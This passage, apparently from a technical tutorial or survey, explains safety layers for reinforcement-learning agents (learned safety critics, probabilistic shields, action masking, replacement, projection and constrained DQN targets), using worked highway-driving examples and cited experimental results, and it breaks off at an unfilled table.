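Sue and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car whose shortest route to the goal ran through a forbidden zone. They set the filter's threshold to 67.38 using a parameter search and averaged the results over ten training runs. Without the filter, the car earned an average return of 46.4 but stayed safe in 1.7 per cent of episodes. With it, every episode was safe and the average return fell to 7.1. A Lagrangian method and a reward penalty also kept every episode safe, with average returns of 2.8 and −2.1.

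They then applied the same filter to policies that had not trained with it. Even uniformly random actions produced no violations, which is strong evidence that the safety came from the filter. Only a policy trained with PPO had violations, and it stayed safe in 98.8 per cent of episodes. Sue and colleagues attribute the violations to randomness in PPO and in their own safety agent, which was not a DQN in the simulations.

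The experiment with a soft robotic limb used a DQN whose actions were four diagonal movements. The filter had to keep the limb's bend below 30 degrees during a fixed sequence of commands meant to trace a diamond. The DQN learned in a simulator built from recorded random movements, and the simulator's predictions were typically off by about 15 degrees. With a threshold of 90, the real limb stayed within the boundary, but the filter was very conservative. The theory behind the zero threshold did not strictly apply, because the penalty depends on time and the DQN's input contained only angles and angular speeds. In this test of one limb and one sequence of movements, a large safety margin compensated for a poor simulator.

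### Missed dangers and false alarms

A learned test can miss a danger by passing an unsafe action, or raise a false alarm by blocking a safe one. Suppose a critic evaluates 1,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe. With a risk limit of 0.2, it might pass 10 of the unsafe actions and block 45 of the safe ones. With a limit of 0.05, it might pass only 2 unsafe actions but block 270 safe ones. For a given critic, changing the risk limit can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

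More data can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers if it covers the states where the critic is uncertain. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) varied the number of random trajectories in the training data. With few trajectories, the data consisted mostly of safe states, and a standard learned filter became unreliable. A version that also treated unfamiliar states as failures remained robust. This approach causes more false alarms in unfamiliar states but misses fewer dangers.

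In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) achieve a similar effect by changing the critic's training loss. An added term raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the replay buffer. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore gets a high risk estimate. They prove that, with high probability, each updated policy's chance of failure stays below a bound that depends on the chosen limit, the sampling error and the size of the policy update. In simulated robot tasks, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning.

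Further training also corrects missed dangers more easily than false alarms. A missed danger eventually causes a failure, which enters the buffer and raises the estimated risk. A false alarm stops the agent from taking the action, so the agent never collects evidence that the action was safe.

### Learning about failure without failing

The critic must be trained on examples of failure, which the safety layer is meant to prevent. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that an agent that learns online from only a failure signal must fail a few times. Their agent failed repeatedly early in training, even with a limit of zero, because the critic was still inaccurate.

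Unsafe examples become scarce again once the layer works well. If one step in 1,000 ends in a collision, a replay buffer of 100,000 steps contains about 100 collisions. If the rate falls to one in 50,000, the buffer contains about two, and only about one in 780 random batches of 64 steps includes a collision. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) warn that a critic trained on such data can lose what it learned about earlier failures and start to miss dangers. They store unsafe examples in a separate buffer and draw a fixed share of every batch from it. However, oversampling failures can push the estimated risk above the true frequency, so the designer should set the threshold by checking the trained critic's outputs.

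The first failures can also happen where they do no harm. Srinivasan and colleagues trained their critic in a preliminary phase where failures were tolerable, such as a simulation or a slower version of the task. Before the agent starts its task, *Recovery RL* (2020) uses recorded data to learn where violations occur. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which concerns assisted driving in motorsport, creates dangerous situations during training by accelerating the car and then pushing it towards the edge of the safe region.

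Data from cautious behaviour alone are not enough either. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot handling a bag. A policy trained only for safety may never grasp the bag, so its data contain little about the actions the filter will later have to evaluate. For the highway agent, the training data should include the overtaking and close following that a reward-seeking DQN will propose.

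A safety test can also start from a cautious policy that already works. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds the cost so far in an episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the cautious policy takes over after the proposed action. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy acts instead. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this keeps every training episode within the safety constraint, if the learned model's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated and some further assumptions hold. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) also compares a pessimistic cost estimate with the remaining budget, but treats the result as a soft risk signal.

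### Shields estimated from a fixed dataset

A designer can estimate the transition probabilities and compute a shield from them instead of training a critic. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a fixed dataset. They assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely each transition is.

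Their method counts how often each action led to each next state and puts an interval around every estimated probability. The interval extends in each direction by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the action occurs in that state and $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true probability. Dividing a total $\delta$ among all transitions ensures that every interval is correct at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals.

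Suppose overtaking led to a collision in 2 per cent of recorded cases, the limit is 5 per cent, and $\delta = 0.1$ is spread over 1,000 transitions. The worst-case risk is 24 per cent with 100 recorded cases, 9 per cent with 1,000, and 4.2 per cent with 10,000. The shield starts to allow overtaking after about 5,500 cases. If the true risk is 2 per cent, all the earlier blocks were false alarms. A shield without intervals would avoid most of them but miss more dangers. For example, an action with a true risk of 10 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of causing no collision in ten tries, and the shield would then estimate its risk as zero.

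With probability at least $1-\delta$, every action the shield allows has a true risk within the limit, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterward. Like other per-decision limits, this does not bound the risk of a whole run. The guarantee also requires at least one action to pass in every state. When no action passes, the practical version allows those closest to the limit.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. Shielded policies outperformed unshielded ones with small datasets, but the difference mostly disappeared with large ones. In a frozen lake crossing task, policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The largest gain came in a maze with moving opponents and about 118,000 states, where the average of the ten worst shielded runs exceeded the average of all unshielded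 runs at every dataset size. These experiments used tables of values, not neural networks. Counting transitions requires discrete states, so a highway agent would need to divide its states into a coarse grid.

### Shields that learn while the agent trains

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the shield as new data arrive. They use tabular Q-learning in five simulated environments and again assume that the possible transitions are known. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the transition probabilities and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if the estimated probability that the agent can remain safe for the next 100 steps is at least 95 per cent.

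At the beginning there are no data, so the intervals are wide and almost every action looks unsafe. If no action passes, the shield allows those whose estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest estimate. This lets the agent continue, but these early estimates are based on almost no evidence, so they give no assurance of safety. The first update changed the allowed actions so much that rewards temporarily fell in three of the environments.

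More data do not automatically remove the false alarms, because the shield treats a little-known action much like a dangerous one. One remedy is to use the optimistic end of each interval. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a worst-case shield blocks it, while an optimistic shield allows it until the data show that it is too dangerous. Another remedy is to let the agent's random exploratory actions bypass the shield. When exploration had to obey the shield, the agent missed better routes in two environments. But if 5 per cent of actions are random, an average of five actions in a 100-step episode go unchecked, so this method allows some violations during training.

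Worst-case estimates did not always produce the safest final policy. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent first found an imperfect route and gathered most of its data there. The route then looked safer than less familiar alternatives, and the shield kept the agent on it. The final policy was unsafe in about 8 per cent of episodes.

The results were better in a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2 per cent of episodes and earned a reward of 30.4. A shield computed from the true probabilities reduced the unsafe share to 4.5 per cent, with a reward of 19.9. The learned shield reduced it to about 4 per cent, but with a reward of only 8.3. Not knowing the probabilities therefore lowered the agent's reward without making it less safe. The share of unsafe episodes also depended on the shield's horizon, the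 number of future steps it covers. It was 47.1 per cent with a horizon of 6 steps and 1.5 per cent with a horizon of 200, where the reward was only 1.2.

The default version in these experiments has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Its estimates approach the true probabilities only as the number of visits to every transition grows without limit. Brorholt and colleagues also tested intervals with a finite-data guarantee, but these needed more data and sometimes remained too wide to be useful. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) point out that their certificate, which assumes a linear model, does not apply when the same data are reused to update the shield online.

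## Blocking, replacing or adjusting an unsafe action

Besides a safety test, the layer needs a rule for what the car should do when the test disallows the action with the highest network output. Suppose the car is approaching a slower vehicle while another vehicle is alongside on the left. The network's outputs are 8 for accelerating, 6 for changing lane to the left, 5 for keeping speed and 3 for braking, so without the layer the car would accelerate. The test allows only keeping speed and braking.

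### Masking

With masking, the greedy choice becomes

$$a = \arg\max_{a' \in A_\varphi(s)} Q(s,a')$$

where $A_\varphi(s)$ is the safe action set. The car keeps its speed, because 5 is the higher of the two remaining values. When the agent explores, it also picks at random only from this set. In code, the layer sets the outputs of disallowed actions to minus infinity before the agent looks for the maximum. Setting them to zero would be a mistake, because zero is higher than the value of any allowed action with a negative estimate.

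Some DQNs use Boltzmann exploration, which gives every action a probability that rises with its Q-value. Masking then sets the probabilities of disallowed actions to zero and divides the others by their sum. If the only allowed actions were keeping speed, with a probability of 0.15, and braking, with 0.05, their probabilities would become 0.75 and 0.25.

Alshiekh and colleagues call this arrangement preemptive shielding, because the layer acts before the agent does. The layer needs access to the code that selects actions, and it tests every action at every step, so its computing time grows in proportion to the number of actions. Checking four actions against a gap rule takes almost no time, but running a reachability calculation for each may not finish before the next decision. Krasowski and colleagues add that masking works poorly if the test can verify only one or a few actions per state,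 since the agent then has too few alternatives to learn from. Masking is usually the natural choice when there are few actions and the test is fast.

A masked agent never proposes a disallowed action, so its intervention rate is always zero. To measure how often the mask changes the agent's choice, a designer must also record which action had the highest Q-value before masking.

Continuous actions are harder to mask because there is no finite list from which to remove the unsafe ones. Krasowski and colleagues proposed scaling the full range of actions down to the allowed range. If accelerations run from −4 to 4 and only those from −1 to 1 pass the safety test, a proposed 2 becomes 0.5. A proposed 1 becomes 0.25, although it was already safe. Their formula also requires both ranges to have the same centre, and it cannot represent a safe set with a hole in it, such as when a vehicle can steer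 left or right around an obstacle but cannot go straight ahead.

### Replacement

With replacement, the agent chooses freely and the layer steps in only if the choice fails the test:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $\psi$ supplies an allowed substitute, either a fixed fallback, which here is braking, or a random draw from the safe action set, which makes the car brake or keep its speed with equal probability. If the network's estimates are right, the fallback has a value 2 units lower than the action chosen by masking, and the random draw has a value 1 unit lower on average.

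The advantage of a fallback is that it needs little computation. The layer tests one action and, if that action fails, executes a substitute that the designer has already shown to be safe, so the number of tests does not depend on how many actions are available. Drawing a random replacement from the full safe set takes as many tests as masking does. When there is too little time to compute that set, Krasowski and colleagues regard a fallback controller as the only feasible option.

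A fallback changes what the agent experiences. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the DQN in this state proposes keeping speed only when it explores and picks that action at random, which happens 2.5 per cent of the time. The car brakes the rest of the time, so the agent collects very little experience of keeping speed, which is the better allowed action. With masking, the car would keep its speed 95 per cent of the time.

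Instead of always using a single manoeuvre, the layer can substitute the action that takes the system furthest from the unsafe region, as in earlier work described by Krasowski and colleagues. The argument is that the extra margin helps when the real system differs from the model. They also cite a study of energy management in which a fixed fallback performed better than random replacement. Whatever the rule, it should stay the same during training, because the convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues requires the layer to pick its substitutes with the same probabilities whenever a given situation occurs.

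Because the layer sits after the agent, it needs no access to the agent's internals and can protect a policy that has already finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues did this with a DQN that played the submarine game *Seaquest* from screen images. The shield, which read the simulator's internal state, made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing before it had rescued any divers. With the shield, the agent never broke these rules and scored about the same as without it. In a second experiment, a DQN steered a simulated car around a block by choosing among eight headings. The unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed.

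The safety layer has to stay on after training because the agent may still propose unsafe actions. If the agent receives the ordinary reward when the layer replaces an unsafe action, training does not discourage it from proposing that action again. Penalizing the proposal discourages it, but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids the action.

### Ranked lists of actions

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit several actions in order of preference. The layer executes the first one that passes its safety check and substitutes its own action only if all of them fail. A DQN can provide this list without running the network again, since it computes the Q-values of all actions at once.

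In the example, the full list is accelerate, change lane, keep speed, brake. The first two actions fail and the third passes, so the car keeps its speed, as it does with masking. A full list sorted by Q-value gives the same result as masking because its first allowed action is the allowed action with the highest Q-value. A shorter list may not include that action. In the example, if the list has only one or two entries, they all fail and the car falls back on braking. To guarantee the same result as masking, the list must be longer than the number of disallowed actions.

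If the agent explores by putting one random action first and sorting the rest by Q-value, the car keeps its speed on 75 per cent of exploratory steps, because the safety layer replaces both disallowed actions with that one. To match masking, the agent has to shuffle the whole list on these steps. The table describes an agent that does this.

| Intervention | Greedy step | Exploratory step | Tests on the greedy step |
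|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Keep speed | Keep 50%, brake 50% | 4 |
| Fixed fallback | Brake | Keep 25%, brake 75% | 1 |
| Random replacement | Keep 50%, brake 50% | Keep 50%, brake 50% | 4 |
| Full ranked list | Keep speed | Keep 50%, brake 50% | 3 |

Using a ranked list can take much less computation than masking because the layer stops at the first action that passes. If the agent's first choice passes on 95 per cent of steps and the layer runs three tests on each of the others, it averages 1.1 tests per step.

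Alshiekh and colleagues compared lists of one and three proposed actions in a small grid world, where a robot using tabular Q-learning had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. The robot found the best route only when it proposed three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones. Otherwise, it settled on a worse route. The longer list also let the robot update more Q-values after each unsafe proposal, so better substitute actions may not fully explain the result.

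### Projection

Projection replaces a disallowed action with the allowed action closest to it:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \arg\min_{\hat a} \; \text{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat a) = 1$$

Projection requires a distance between actions. Ordinary numerical distance works for accelerations or steering angles, but for a list of manoeuvres the designer has to define one. Suppose accelerating counts as +2 metres per second squared, keeping speed as 0 and braking as −4. If accelerating is unsafe and the other two are allowed, projection chooses keeping speed because it is closest to accelerating. Masking would also choose keeping speed if it had a higher Q-value than braking, but would choose braking if braking had the higher Q-value.

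Lane changes have no obvious place on this scale. One could add a second axis for sideways movement and put the lane change at $(0, w)$. In a state where only braking and changing lane are allowed, accelerating at $(2, 0)$ is 6 units from braking and $\sqrt{4 + w^2}$ units from changing lane. The car changes lane if $w = 5$ but brakes if $w = 6$, so an arbitrary choice of units would decide which manoeuvre it performs. Ranking the actions by Q-value avoids this problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise pairs masks with discrete actions and projection with continuous ones.

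Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two places to put the projection. It can be part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, or the last layer of a policy network, so that training takes its effect into account directly. They prove that both versions have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. In both, different unsafe proposals can become the same safe action, a problem they call action aliasing. For example, if the highest allowed acceleration is 0.5, proposals of 1, 1.5 and 2 all become 0.5 and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from the reward which proposal was nearest to safe. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was inside the policy network, although suitable penalties largely compensated for it. A DQN has no policy network, so only the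 first version applies to it.

### A closed-form correction

Finding the closest allowed action usually means solving an optimisation problem at every step. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* avoids this by using a simple model of how actions affect safety. Let $c(s)$ be a measured quantity that must not exceed a limit $C$, such as the required clearance from another vehicle minus the actual clearance. A neural network takes the state and outputs a vector $g(s)$, which estimates how strongly each component of the action changes this quantity:

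$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

For a proposed action $a$, the layer looks for the closest action $a^*$ that is predicted to respect the limit:

$$\min_{a^*} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a^* - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s) + g(s)^\top a^* \le C$$

If the proposed action already respects the limit, it is the solution. Otherwise the solution lies exactly on the limit, and the constraint is said to be active. To find it, write the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

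$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a^* - a \rVert^2 + \lambda\left(c(s) + g(s)^\top a^* - C\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a^*$ to zero gives

$$a^* = a - \lambda\, g(s)$$

Substituting this into $c(s) + g(s)^\top a^* = C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{g(s)^\top a + c(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If it is negative, the layer sets $\lambda$ to zero and leaves the action unchanged. The problem is convex, so the result is the global minimum.

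Suppose a car's action has two components, acceleration and steering to the left, and another vehicle is ahead on the left. The clearance is 3 metres more than required, so $c(s) = -3$, and the limit is $C = 0$. Each unit of acceleration uses up 2 metres of clearance and each unit of steering uses up 1, so $g = (2, 1)$. The agent proposes $a = (2, 1)$. The predicted value is $-3 + 4 + 1 = 2$, which exceeds the limit by 2. Then $\lambda = 2/5 = 0.4$ and

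$$a^* = (2, 1) - 0.4 \times (2, 1) = (1.2,\ 0.6)$$

The new prediction is $-3 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 0$, which is at the limit. The action has moved by about 0.89 units. Reducing only the acceleration, to $(1, 1)$, would also reach the limit but move the action by 1 unit.

With several constraints, the layer computes $\lambda$ for each one and corrects only for the constraint with the largest $\lambda$. This is exact if at most one constraint is active. Suppose a barrier on the right also requires a steering value of at least 0.8. The proposed action meets that requirement, but the corrected steering of 0.6 violates it. The correct action is $(1.1, 0.8)$, but the formula does not produce it because both constraints are active. A general solver can handle such cases, and the paper also suggests merging constraints, for example by using only the distance to the nearer of two walls.

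The 2018 experiments used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control in which one network outputs the action and another estimates its value. In two tasks, the agent set a ball's velocity to make it follow a target along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it controlled a spaceship's engines in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Crossing a boundary ended the episode and counted as a violation. The layer began correcting actions slightly before the boundary to allow for inertia.

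For each task, $g$, a network with only ten hidden neurons, was trained on data from 1,000 episodes of random actions. DDPG with the layer had no violations in any evaluation episode across all four tasks and all ten random seeds. The experimenters also tested a penalty near the boundaries as an alternative to the layer. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, and many episodes ended in violations at every width. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target reliably. Violations cut episodes short, so the other agents had less time to find the reward, which was available only at the target.

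When each training episode repeated a single random action, the network's predictions improved but the layer protected the agent less well, so varied data mattered more than a low prediction error. The tasks suited a model that predicts one step ahead, because the agent could avoid a boundary by changing its action within a few steps. A car that takes several seconds to brake would need a larger margin or a safety signal that includes its braking distance. The paper notes that discrete actions are simpler to handle, since a trained classifier can remove the unsafe ones.

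### Barrier functions and predictive filters

Two other formulations look further ahead. A control barrier function $h(s)$ is at least zero in a set of safe states and negative outside it. The layer limits how quickly $h$ may fall:

$$\nabla h(s)^\top \dot s \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

Here $\dot s$ is the state's rate of change, which depends on the action, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Suppose a robot sets its speed directly, $h$ is its distance from a wall in metres, and $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$. The robot may approach the wall at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, and the limit falls to zero at the wall. If the agent proposes 8 metres per second at 10 metres, projection reduces the speed to 5.

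If actions affect the motion linearly, finding the closest allowed action is a quadratic program, which standard solvers solve quickly. Krasowski and colleagues point out that finding a valid $h$ is harder, especially when obstacles move.

A predictive filter applies the same conditions to a plan as the reachability check described earlier, but it searches for a whole sequence of actions, the first of which is as close as possible to the agent's proposal. The layer executes only that first action and plans again at the next step, keeping the previous plan as a backup. For fast systems, filters that allow for disturbances often have to use linear models to compute a plan in time. Both formulations make sense where engineers already have a barrier function or a predictive controller for the system.

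### A benchmark with one shared safe set

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three interventions on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent balances a pendulum, whose state is its angle and angular speed. In the other, a quadrotor that can move only in a vertical plane must hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor has six state variables and two controls. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each: DQN, PPO with discrete actions, PPO with continuous actions, and TD3 and SAC, which also use continuous actions. For each task they computed one control-invariant set and used it for every intervention, so differences between the interventions' results cannot come from the safety test.

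No agent with a safety layer violated the constraints, but unprotected agents did during training, in some cases even after their performance had stopped improving. On the pendulum, a DQN's average reward after training was −0.07 whether it used masking, replacement, projection or no safety layer.

The differences were larger in the quadrotor task. The table gives averages over 30 test episodes for agents that received no penalty for interventions. Rewards closer to zero are better.

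| Algorithm | Reward, random replacement | Reward, projection | Intervention rate, random replacement | Intervention rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0% | 12% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | 2% | 46% |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | 23% | 47% |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | 12% | 26% |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.20 | 5% | 52% |

Random replacement led to higher reward than projection with four of the five algorithms, and to fewer interventions with all five. Its training reward, averaged over the algorithms, was also the highest of the three interventions. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection tends to put the system at the edge of the safe region. The set of safe actions is small there, so the next proposed action is more likely to be unsafe too. Small numerical errors also sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so the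 layer still needed a fallback.

Masking was the best intervention for TD3, with an average reward of −0.16, but the worst for DQN, with −0.15. The masked DQN's reward varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so its average is weak evidence against masking. The benchmark's "intervention rate" for masking measures the size of the safe action set and is not comparable with the rates in the table.

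For discrete PPO, replacing unsafe actions with a fixed fallback led to a lower reward than random replacement (−0.34 against −0.13), but for continuous PPO it led to a higher one (−0.27 against −0.39). Penalising interventions generally raised the reward and lowered the intervention rate. The safety layer was not always necessary for a good final result. Without it, discrete PPO earned −0.11 in the test episodes and committed no violations, while the three continuous agents had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent.

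Based on this experience, Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement for continuous actions, consider masking easy and effective for discrete ones, and advise against projection unless a suitable formulation already exists. They expect the results to carry over to real systems, which engineers often simplify to a few variables, but call for tests on more complex tasks. Such tests matter for the highway agent because a random allowed action could make it brake unnecessarily in front of another car, whereas a random allowed thrust in a hovering task is often a small mistake that the agent can correct at the next step.

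Driving studies in the same survey do not establish whether masking or projection works better. In a study of adaptive cruise control, an agent with masking learned slightly faster than one with projection. In another study, the masked agent reached its goal less often, but it had only three coarse actions, while the agent with projection could choose any value in a continuous range. The difference in available actions, as well as the type of intervention, could therefore have affected the result.

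### Later comparisons

*Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) compares penalties, projection, replacement and masking in a navigation task. The agent moves towards a goal in steps of fixed length and chooses the angle of each turn. Obstacles rule out some angles, but the agent's input contains no information about the obstacles. When agents trained without obstacles and encountered them only in testing, masking the Q-values of discrete actions was the only effective method. This is probably because a Q-network gives a value for every action, so the agent can take the next-best action when the best is blocked, whereas many continuous policies output only one action. When obstacles were present during training, the best method depended on the task. The success of masking after obstacle-free training suggests that adding a mask to an existing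 DQN may work, although its Q-values would still be calculated as if later actions were unrestricted.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested a newer form of projection on larger systems. Their layer simulates a learned backup policy from the current state and allows only actions that keep a safe recovery possible. They compared it with a standard barrier-function filter and with model predictive shielding, which switches to a backup controller when the proposed action would make recovery impossible. They tested each method with ten seeds and 1,000 episodes per seed. In one task, a quadrotor with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop without crossing a ceiling. All three methods were safe in every episode. The average position error was 0.59 metres with the new projection, 1.99 with predictive shielding and 3.71 with the barrier-function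 filter. A decision took 0.62 milliseconds.

The methods used different safe sets, so this result does not show that projection is better than replacement. When Yun and colleagues kept the projection but used a hand-designed backup policy, the quadrotor's error rose from 0.59 to 1.34 metres. In their simpler lane-keeping task, the same change raised the sideways error from 0.53 to 0.97 metres. Predictive shielding had a smaller error there, 0.68 metres, but was safe in only 97.8 per cent of episodes. A better safe set can therefore matter as much as the choice of intervention.

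Removing the quadrotor's safety layer after training reduced the share of safe episodes from 100 per cent to zero. Adding the layer only after training kept every episode safe, but tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse than when the agent had trained with it.

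## Training a Q-network behind a safety layer

A layer that filters actions during training also changes what the network learns. It affects four parts of a DQN: the greedy choice, random exploration, the maximum inside the bootstrap target, and the replay buffer. Mistakes in the first two soon lead to violations, but mistakes in the target or the buffer are easier to miss because the layer still blocks every action that fails its test, and the agent just performs worse than it could.

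Masking restricts both the greedy choice and exploration to the safe action set. The mask also has to cover the purely random steps that DQN programs often use to fill the buffer before learning starts. These steps are easy to overlook because their code may be separate from the code for ordinary exploration. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, the DQN began with 500 such steps on the pendulum and 100 on the quadrotor.

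### The maximum in the bootstrap target

Suppose the car keeps its speed behind a slower vehicle, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state where the target network's outputs are 4 for keeping speed, 7 for accelerating, 3 for braking and 5 for changing lane to the left. The discount factor is 0.9. The standard target uses the highest output:

$$y = 1 + 0.9 \times 7 = 7.3$$

But in the new state the safety test allows only keeping speed and braking, so the car will not accelerate. If the maximum covers only the allowed actions, the target is

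$$y = 1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$$

The general form is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_\varphi(s')} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

where $A_\varphi(s')$ is the safe action set of the next state, not of the state in which the car acted.

The gap between 7.3 and 4.6 can change decisions that the layer doesn't restrict. Suppose that in the earlier state the left lane was still free, the layer allowed both actions, and changing lane was worth 6. If keeping speed is valued at 7.3, the car stays in its lane and gets stuck behind the slower vehicle, but if it is valued at 4.6, the car changes lane in time.

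The 7 is also little more than a guess. Only transitions in which the car accelerated train the output for accelerating, and the layer prevents such transitions in states like this one. The output therefore depends on the network's initial weights and on what it learned in other states, such as those with an open road ahead, where accelerating leads to high reward. Some guesses will be too low and others too high, but the target uses the highest, so the errors that reach it tend to be overestimates.

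A DQN without a layer would eventually accelerate, collide and lower its estimate. With the layer, this correction never happens, and the error spreads to earlier states. An overestimate of 3 in one state adds 2.7 to the target one step earlier and, if the car follows the same route, about 1 to the target ten steps earlier. Even an accurate estimate of 7 would be wrong to use, because it would apply to a car that is free to accelerate.

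### Constrained DQN

In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) use the name "Constrained DQN" for a DQN with the restricted target. For every batch, their algorithm computes the safe action set of each next state and takes the maximum Q-value over that set. The agent also chooses the best allowed action when it acts. Krasowski and colleagues give the same target for a masked DQN, and *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses it with a table of values instead of a network.

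The alternative is to train an ordinary DQN and filter its actions only at execution. Kalweit and colleagues prove with a small example that the resulting policy can be safe without being the best safe policy. The agent first chooses between an upper and a lower path. The lower path is safe and returns 2. The upper path forks into an unsafe branch that returns 3 and a safe branch that returns 1. Ordinary Q-learning assigns the upper path a value of 3, so the agent takes it. The filter then blocks the unsafe branch, and the agent receives 1. Q-learning with the restricted target assigns the upper path a value of 1, so the agent takes the lower path and receives 2.

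They then extended this example to between 1 and 10 tempting upper branches and compared the restricted update with ordinary Q-learning that received a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. The restricted update needed 25 per cent fewer samples to find the best policy with one branch, and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten. The penalised learner has to discover each unsafe state, which the restricted learner's safety test already identifies.

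The main experiment used a simulated highway with 20 to 80 vehicles. The agent could keep its lane or change to the left or right, while a separate controller handled speed and distance. The reward depended only on how close the car came to its desired speed. The agent had to obey a safety rule for lane changes and a keep-right rule, and it could make no more than two lane changes in ten seconds.

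The lane-change limit needs a prediction of what the agent will do next. For this, the network has additional outputs that estimate the number of lane changes over the next $h$ steps:

$$J_1(s,a) = j, \qquad J_h(s,a) = j + J_{h-1}(s', a^*)$$

Here $j$ is 1 if the current action is a lane change and 0 otherwise, and $a^*$ is the allowed action with the highest Q-value in the next state. These equations give the training targets for one transition. One step lasts two seconds, so an action passes if $J_5 \le 2$. Because the horizon is finite, the estimated count of lane changes needs no discounting. However, the safe action set now depends on the agent's policy, so the set changes during training.

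All methods learned from the same 500,000 transitions, collected by a randomly exploring agent. Over ten training runs, only Constrained DQN met every constraint at every step, and it also drove close to the desired speed. The DQN with filtering only at execution never changed lanes, so it broke no limit on lane changes but stayed stuck behind slow traffic.

This comparison isolates the effect of the target well, since the data were identical. The competing methods also had the safety rule switched on at execution, so the results differed in speed, keeping right and the number of lane changes, and they don't show that the restricted target prevents collisions. The complete failure of execution-only filtering may also be specific to this task. The lane-change limit itself may be the cause. If the unrestricted policy is likely to change lanes often, the predicted number of changes may exceed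 two and block even the first change.

Kalweit and colleagues also tried two kinds of penalty, one in the reward and one in the training loss, with 50 random settings each. The resulting agents either drove fast and often broke the keep-right and lane-change rules, or drove slowly and rarely broke them. These searches used half as many training updates as the main experiment, so longer tuning might have produced a better compromise.

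A Q-network with a restricted target can learn from data collected without a safety layer. In a further test, Constrained DQN learned from about 20,000 transitions from recordings of German motorways, including about 5,000 lane changes. In the simulator, it then matched the agent trained on simulated data when there were 20 to 40 vehicles, but their results differed more with 50 or more. It outperformed the DQN with execution-only filtering, even though that DQN had trained in the test simulator.

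Execution-only filtering did work in the navigation task of Grams, where the agent can usually reach the goal by another turn if one is blocked, so the unrestricted values remain fairly reliable for choosing actions. They are less reliable when an early decision commits the agent to a path whose best continuation is forbidden.

### The Guardian ablation

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a safety component, the Guardian, with an ablation, which removes one component of a system at a time to measure its contribution. The Guardian projects disallowed actions at execution and restricts the value update to allowed actions, which the paper calls a guarded backup. Unlike a plain DQN, the learner trains a policy network together with several Q-networks, uses both recorded and new data, and receives a bonus for varied behaviour. The guarded backup averages over the policy's allowed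 actions instead of taking the maximum, but it serves the same purpose as the restricted target.

The scores below come from six Atari games. The middle column shows the scores of the system that filtered actions at execution but used the ordinary value update.

| Game | Full method | Execution filter only | No Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
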